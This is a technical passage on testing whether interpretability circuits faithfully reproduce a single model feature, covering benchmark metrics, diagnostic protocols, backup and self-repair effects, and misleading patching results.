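Small circuits are easier to understand but usually reproduce less. For example, one 86-node circuit for verb agreement that Marks and colleagues interpret has a faithfulness of 0.21. They also report a higher average faithfulness for circuits of under 100 nodes, which is compatible with this result because the average covers four sentence types.

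With the activations used above, a circuit that scored 0.21 would bring the feature's activation to only 1 + 0.21 × 7 ≈ 2.5 instead of 8. An interpretation of that circuit may be correct for the part of the computation it covers, but most of the feature's activation would come from outside the circuit.

The score also overstates how much the circuit does by itself. Marks and colleagues tested on held-out sentences and replaced ablated nodes with their average at the same token position, but they only ablated nodes from layer 2 upwards. They left the earlier layers intact because nodes there often respond to particular words, which might not appear in the test sentences. This is reasonable for verb agreement. For a citation feature, however, the detectors of brackets and years might be in those earlier layers, and the score would include their contribution even if the circuit omitted them.

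The analyst can test a larger circuit and diagram a smaller part of it for explanation, as long as they report a separate score for each. If the larger circuit scores 0.9 and the part in the diagram scores 0.3, readers can see how much the diagram leaves out.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that it doesn't have to choose one. It plots the normalised score against size and reports the area under the curve, called the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and the area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance (CMD). A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

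A circuit of randomly chosen edges typically scores near 0 until it contains half the model, and its score then rises to 1 as it grows to include the whole model. This gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, so even random selection gets some credit. *MIB*'s random circuits had CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports CMDs between 0.00 and 0.22 for EAP-IG on every combination of model and task. A newer method that removes edges with inconsistent effects got between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight combinations, but 0.45 on a ninth. Patching every edge individually was not always better than estimating its effect. On the two-names task, patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT2-small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5.

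By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* was first on the public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of the model's parts. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked parts, moves the others towards their values on a matched text, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer. One training run therefore gives a circuit of every size.

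A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does, since circuits that matched the model would score about 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released circuits with JuntaLearner's on the public test data and found that CMD reversed the ranking. They added up 1 − CMD over 12 combinations, so a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner got 9.1 and *Matryoshka attribution* got 1.0. But *Matryoshka attribution*'s faithfulness rose earlier as circuits grew, so it was better at finding small circuits that work.

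Both of *MIB*'s summary scores give little weight to small circuits, because they use a linear scale for circuit size. Circuits smaller than 10% of the model account for only a tenth of the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues and *Matryoshka attribution* each propose a summary score that uses a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

CMD is the better metric for a feature circuit, because a circuit that gives the feature an activation of 40 when the full model gives it 8 is wrong. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD penalises methods for finding parts with negative effects, since including these parts lowers the circuit's score. A feature circuit needs its inhibitory parts, so the analyst should judge those parts on near misses (similar inputs that don't activate the feature) as well as on inputs where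 the feature is active.

### CircuitKIT's diagnostics

Seth and colleagues argue for reporting several measurements instead of one overall score. CircuitKIT calculates six:

1. Patching: the normalised score with resampling.
2. Ablation: the same score with zeros or averages.
3. Stability: how much the circuit changes when the search uses a different sample of texts.
4. Robustness: how much the patching score changes when the texts are paraphrased or altered in other ways.
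5. Baselines: a comparison with random circuits, and with parts chosen for their large weights, of the same size.
6. Generalisation: the circuit's score on a related task, divided by its score on the original.

Most of these tests can be applied to a feature by measuring the target feature's activation instead of the model's output. A robustness test would edit the input in ways that leave the feature active, such as changing the surname in a citation. A generalisation test might check whether a circuit found on medical papers also reproduces the feature on history books.

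In a trial on six models and two tasks, the patching scores were all at least 0.91, while the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. These circuits can be very large, which makes the high patching scores less impressive. For the two-names task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit kept 371 of 528 nodes (70%) and had a patching score of 1.00 and an ablation score of 0.35. Circuits that large must be compared with random ones. Where the ratio was defined, the circuits did between 1.2 and 7.2 times as well as random ones.

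### A protocol for one feature

The following steps combine these tests for a single feature. Published studies of single features have used some of these steps, and others have precedents in work on tasks.

1. Set aside inputs that played no part in finding the circuit. Include weak and strong activations, near misses and random text. Hamblin and colleagues did part of this when they split a filter's images into random halves and tested each half's circuit on the other.

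2. Decide in advance what counts as firing, how large an error is acceptable, and which ablations to use. Resampling from near misses, the mean over ordinary text, and zero would cover the main choices. Hamblin and colleagues set the removed weights to zero. Miller and colleagues supply the case for using several ablations, from circuits for tasks.

3. Run the circuit alone. Report the normalised score on active inputs, and the absolute error and agreement on firing for each group of inputs. Hamblin and colleagues ran their circuits alone at many sizes and reported correlations.

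4. Remove the circuit and leave the rest running. Report how much of the activation survives and whether it still varies with the original. Palit and colleagues took the first half of this step when they ablated the latents specific to a toxicity probe.

5. Intervene in the other direction. Copy the circuit's activations from a citation into a near miss and check that the feature switches on. Then copy everything except the circuit and check that it stays off. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured individual edges in both directions, although their circuit explains verb agreement rather than one feature.

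6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random circuits of equal size, drawn from parts that are active on the test inputs. If the real circuit beats every random one, 29 of them are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of such circuits, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Lepori and colleagues compared their circuits for grammatical variables with random neurons from the same block, but only for removal.

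7. Remove the circuit's parts one at a time, and drop any whose removal makes no difference on any group of inputs, including the near misses. The test by Shi and colleagues is a precedent from circuits for tasks.

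## When a circuit that passes the tests still misleads

A bad circuit can get a high faithfulness score if the ablation is lenient or if the search optimised the score directly. But a circuit can mislead even after a careful search and fair tests, because other circuits may reproduce the feature equally well or the same parts may drive hundreds of unrelated features. The tests can also mislead, because a model may respond to an ablation or a patch in ways it never does on ordinary text.

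### Many circuits for one feature

Suppose the target is

f = max(x, y)

where one attention head supplies x and another supplies y. Both are 1 when a year comes just before the semicolon and 0 otherwise. If we set everything except the first head to zero, the target is max(1, 0) = 1 after a year and 0 elsewhere, exactly as in the full model. The same is true if we keep only the second head. These two circuits have no parts in common, and each reproduces the feature perfectly.

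Removing the circuit, which contains only the first head, leaves the target at max(0, 1) = 1, so that head is sufficient but not necessary. A circuit containing both heads passes the removal test but fails the minimality test, because dropping either head alone leaves the target unchanged. No set of parts passes every test, since the model computes the feature twice. The correct explanation is that either head is enough, which a list of parts cannot express.

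Gradient-based methods can miss the second head entirely. If x is 1.01 and y is 1, the gradient is 1 for x and 0 for y, so attribution patching predicts that removing the first head will lower the target by 1.01, but the target falls by only 0.01.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts how many explanations fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. In one MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, 85 different circuits gave the right answer on every test input. The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. On average, 536 interpretations per circuit were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

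Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts probably overstate the problem for a feature, because a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right yes-or-no answers, whatever the exact size of its output. Many of the 85 circuits might fail if they had to match a specific activation, such as 8. Still, choosing the smallest circuit does not fully solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments either.

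One reply in the same paper is that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. In the example, either head is enough to predict when the feature is active, but someone who wants to switch the feature off needs to know about both.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether finding two different circuits means that a model has two mechanisms. Each prompt contained a series of random words, then distracting words, then a repeat of the start of the series, and the model had to supply the next word. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

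Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search, even though the circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared an average of only 37% of their combined edges, but two from the same band shared only 38%.

The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band were specialised for it. They added these edges to the ones that appeared under all five conditions and measured accuracy on every band. The average gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band, depending on the model, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly on their own. In every model except the smallest, edges that appeared under at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked.

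A test like this could be too weak to detect separate mechanisms. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

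In a smaller experiment on verb agreement, the differing edges were also largely interchangeable. But both experiments used edges between whole heads and MLP layers, so the word bands could still depend on different features inside those parts, or on the same parts at different token positions.

This result matters when an analyst splits a unit into separate mechanisms based on which components contribute to it. Suppose the analyst finds one circuit for a latent using citations in medical papers and a different circuit for the same latent using citations in history books. Before describing these as two mechanisms, the analyst should run each circuit on the other set of texts. If both circuits work on both sets, the fact that they have different components is not evidence of two mechanisms.

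The study also found that a common way of scoring circuits can make incomplete ones look good. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any part that belongs to the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. Scored this way, the core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.51–0.99 across the models, compared with 0.12–0.62 with only the selected connections.

### Parts that everything depends on

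A circuit can be necessary for a feature without being specific to it. If most features in a model depend on the first MLP layer, removing that layer will switch off the target feature and most others.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this for six tasks, including addition, evaluating logical expressions and answering science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. They then asked two questions:

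- Consistency: how much of each example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit?
- Specificity: how much more accuracy does a task lose when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is?

The results for Gemma-2-2B, the one model in which they also tested SAE latents, were:

| Parts | Consistency | Specificity (share of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
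| MLP neurons | 9% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17% on average | 28.3% |

Circuits made of whole heads and layers were nearly the same across examples, but they were also similar across tasks. Ablating the addition circuit hurt performance on the science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for those questions. Across all five models, the choice of attribution method affected these circuits more than the choice of task. Circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for circuits found with integrated gradients and relevance patching for the same task.

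Circuits of latents were about a tenth the size of circuits of neurons and equally specific, but they were specific only in that ablating them hurt their own task more than others. Ablating a task's own latents eliminated accuracy on addition and reduced it by 55–72% on three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's latents still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26–31%.

In the task of choosing between two names, ablating the 256 latents common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own highest-scoring latents made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. An analyst who kept only the common latents would therefore have described the template and missed the latents that select the name.

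These experiments concern tasks, and nobody has measured how much the circuits for a large set of individual features overlap. Some overlap is expected and does not make an explanation wrong. Features for citations, footnotes and computer code could all use the same bracket detector. That detector would belong in the citation circuit, but removing it would also affect the footnote and code features.

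The claim that a circuit "implements a single feature" can mean two things. The weaker claim, which tests of sufficiency and necessity can support, is that the circuit's parts produce the feature. The stronger claim is that those parts do little else. Testing that requires measuring other features. Removing edges instead of nodes helps, because an edge that ends at the target affects no other feature directly, though edges further back can still affect many features.

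### Parts that take over after an ablation

In the max(x, y) example, both heads supply the signal all the time, but other backups become active only when another component is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each remaining layer contributed directly to the model's original answer.

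Ablating an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally make the top answer less likely, also suppressed it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A layer that contributed 10 to an answer's score could therefore appear to contribute only 3.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate both responses with a small example. Let y = x + g, where x normally equals an input u, and g comes from a later part of the model:

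- Self-repair: g is 0 while x is intact and u when x is missing, so y is always u.
- Erasure: g is always −x, so y is always 0.

In both cases, setting x to zero has no effect on y, so ablation alone can't distinguish them from a case in which x has no role.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a partial form of erasure. If an early part writes x and a later part writes −0.7x in response, the net result is 0.3x. Ablating the early part also removes the later part's response, so the measured loss is only 0.3x.

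Layer normalisation can also hide part of the effect of removing a component. The removal often shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose two components add 1 and 2 in the direction the target reads, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to that direction with length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so the target receives 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the component that added 1 reduces this to 2/√20, or about 0.45. With the original normalisation factor, it would have fallen to 2/5 = 0.4, so the rescaling hides about a quarter of the effect.

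When the target is a feature inside the model, only changes between the ablated part and that feature matter. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 compensated. That compensation could not affect a feature in layer 19, but it could affect one in layer 25. Even there, it might restore the model's answer without restoring the feature. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether features have backups of this kind.

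There is some evidence that compensation can begin in the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. This happens mostly in the first two thirds of the model. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the contribution completely made the next layer write partly in the missing direction, especially in early layers.

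A target only a layer or two above the ablated part could therefore be affected. But Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use. They also measured the overall direction of each layer's output rather than individual features, so their experiment doesn't show how often a particular feature recovers.

### Patches that activate a dormant route

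Some researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole part of the model. If they think a direction represents "a year comes just before", they copy only the component along that direction from one run into another. The patch can appear to work even when the model never uses the direction that way.

Consider a target that reads three neurons:

f = 2h₂ + h₃

On a citation, the neurons' activations are (1, 0, 1), so f = 1. On a matched text without a year, they are (0, 0, 0), so f = 0. Neuron 1 tracks the year but has no connection to the target. Neuron 2 has a strong connection to the target but is zero on both texts. Only neuron 3 carries the year information to the target.

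Suppose we now patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes neuron 3. Copying the value along this direction from the text without a year into the citation subtracts (½, ½, 0) and gives (½, −½, 1), so the target becomes 2 × (−½) + 1 = 0. Copying in the opposite direction gives (½, ½, 0), and the target becomes 1. The patch switches the feature off and on completely, even though the direction contains nothing that the target uses on these texts. The patch works because it converts the difference in neuron 1 into activity in neuron 2, which activates a dormant route.

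*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recounts a 2023 argument by Makelov, Lange and Nanda that explanations based on such patches may misrepresent the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, defending distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to find directions whose patches have the effects predicted by a proposed algorithm. They argued, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

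That is a good reason to use such a direction for steering, since patching it in the example controls the target. But it does little to justify a circuit made of neurons 1 and 2, which would omit neuron 3, the only one that matters on ordinary text. Running that circuit alone would reveal the mistake, because the target is zero on both texts when neuron 3 is set to zero.

Later experiments give more reasons for caution. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested two different algorithms for XOR on the same small network, looking for groups of neurons where patches had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a relative of distributed alignment search to find subspaces that distinguish rare words from common ones. Patches in these subspaces, which had only 12 to 32 dimensions, worked perfectly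 in all five models, but their other tests indicated that the models copied rare and common words in the same way. A perfect patching result may therefore identify a difference in the input rather than a difference in mechanism.

### Circuits that fail on new kinds of text

Random held-out examples may be too similar to the examples used to find the circuit. If every citation in both sets has the form "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", a circuit that detects years will do well on both. But the feature may also respond to "(Poeck, in press; Rinn, in press)", and that circuit would output zero there.

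The example with max(x, y) shows how this can happen to a circuit with a perfect score. Suppose the first head detects years and the second detects surnames. On the original template both are always present, so either head alone reproduces the feature. On the citations marked "in press", x = 0 and y = 1. The full model still gives max(0, 1) = 1, but the circuit with only the first head gives 0.

Circuits for tasks have failed in similar ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in which the published circuit for choosing between two names failed systematically on some harmless inputs. In their own copying experiment, circuits found on common words worked less well on rarer words than circuits found on rarer words did on common ones. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two more common bands of words scored 71.7% on the two rarer bands, while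 circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common ones.

The circuits found on rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the other circuits. This failure therefore probably occurred because the smaller circuits were missing useful edges, not because the model copied rare words by a different mechanism. The direction of the effect also depended on the task, and it reversed for verb agreement in four of the five models.

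When a feature circuit fails on a new template, the analyst can search for a second circuit on that template and test it on both. If the second circuit works on both templates, the original was incomplete. If each circuit works only on its own template, the feature probably has two routes, though they could still serve a single concept. A full account would have to describe both routes.

### Extra tests

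Each of these failures calls for a different test:

| Failure | Extra test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Another circuit works equally well | Remove the circuit and search again in what remains | A second circuit also reproduces the feature |
| Different circuits look like different mechanisms | Run each circuit on the other's inputs | Each works on both sets |
| The circuit is not specific | Remove it and measure unrelated features in the target's layer | They fall about as much as the target |
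| Other parts compensate | Repeat the ablation while holding the parts between the circuit and the target at their original values | The effect becomes much larger |
| A patch activates a dormant route | Patch the full activations of the neurons that dominate the direction | The effect disappears |
| The circuit fails on new inputs | Hold out whole templates instead of random examples | The error rises sharply on the new template |

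The second search should use a different attribution method as well as new texts, since methods can share a blind spot.

To test specificity, the analyst could choose 100 other latents from the target's layer, with texts that activate each one. They would remove the citation circuit, measure the drop in each latent's activation as a percentage of its normal value, and subtract the average drop among the 100 from the target's drop. If the citation latent drops by 90% and the others by an average of 15%, the difference is 75 percentage points. If the others drop by 85%, the difference is only 5 points, and the circuit consists mainly of parts that the whole layer depends on. The 100 latents should include some related ones, such as latents for footnotes and for semicolons in code. Otherwise, a circuit that handles semicolons in general could appear specific to citations.
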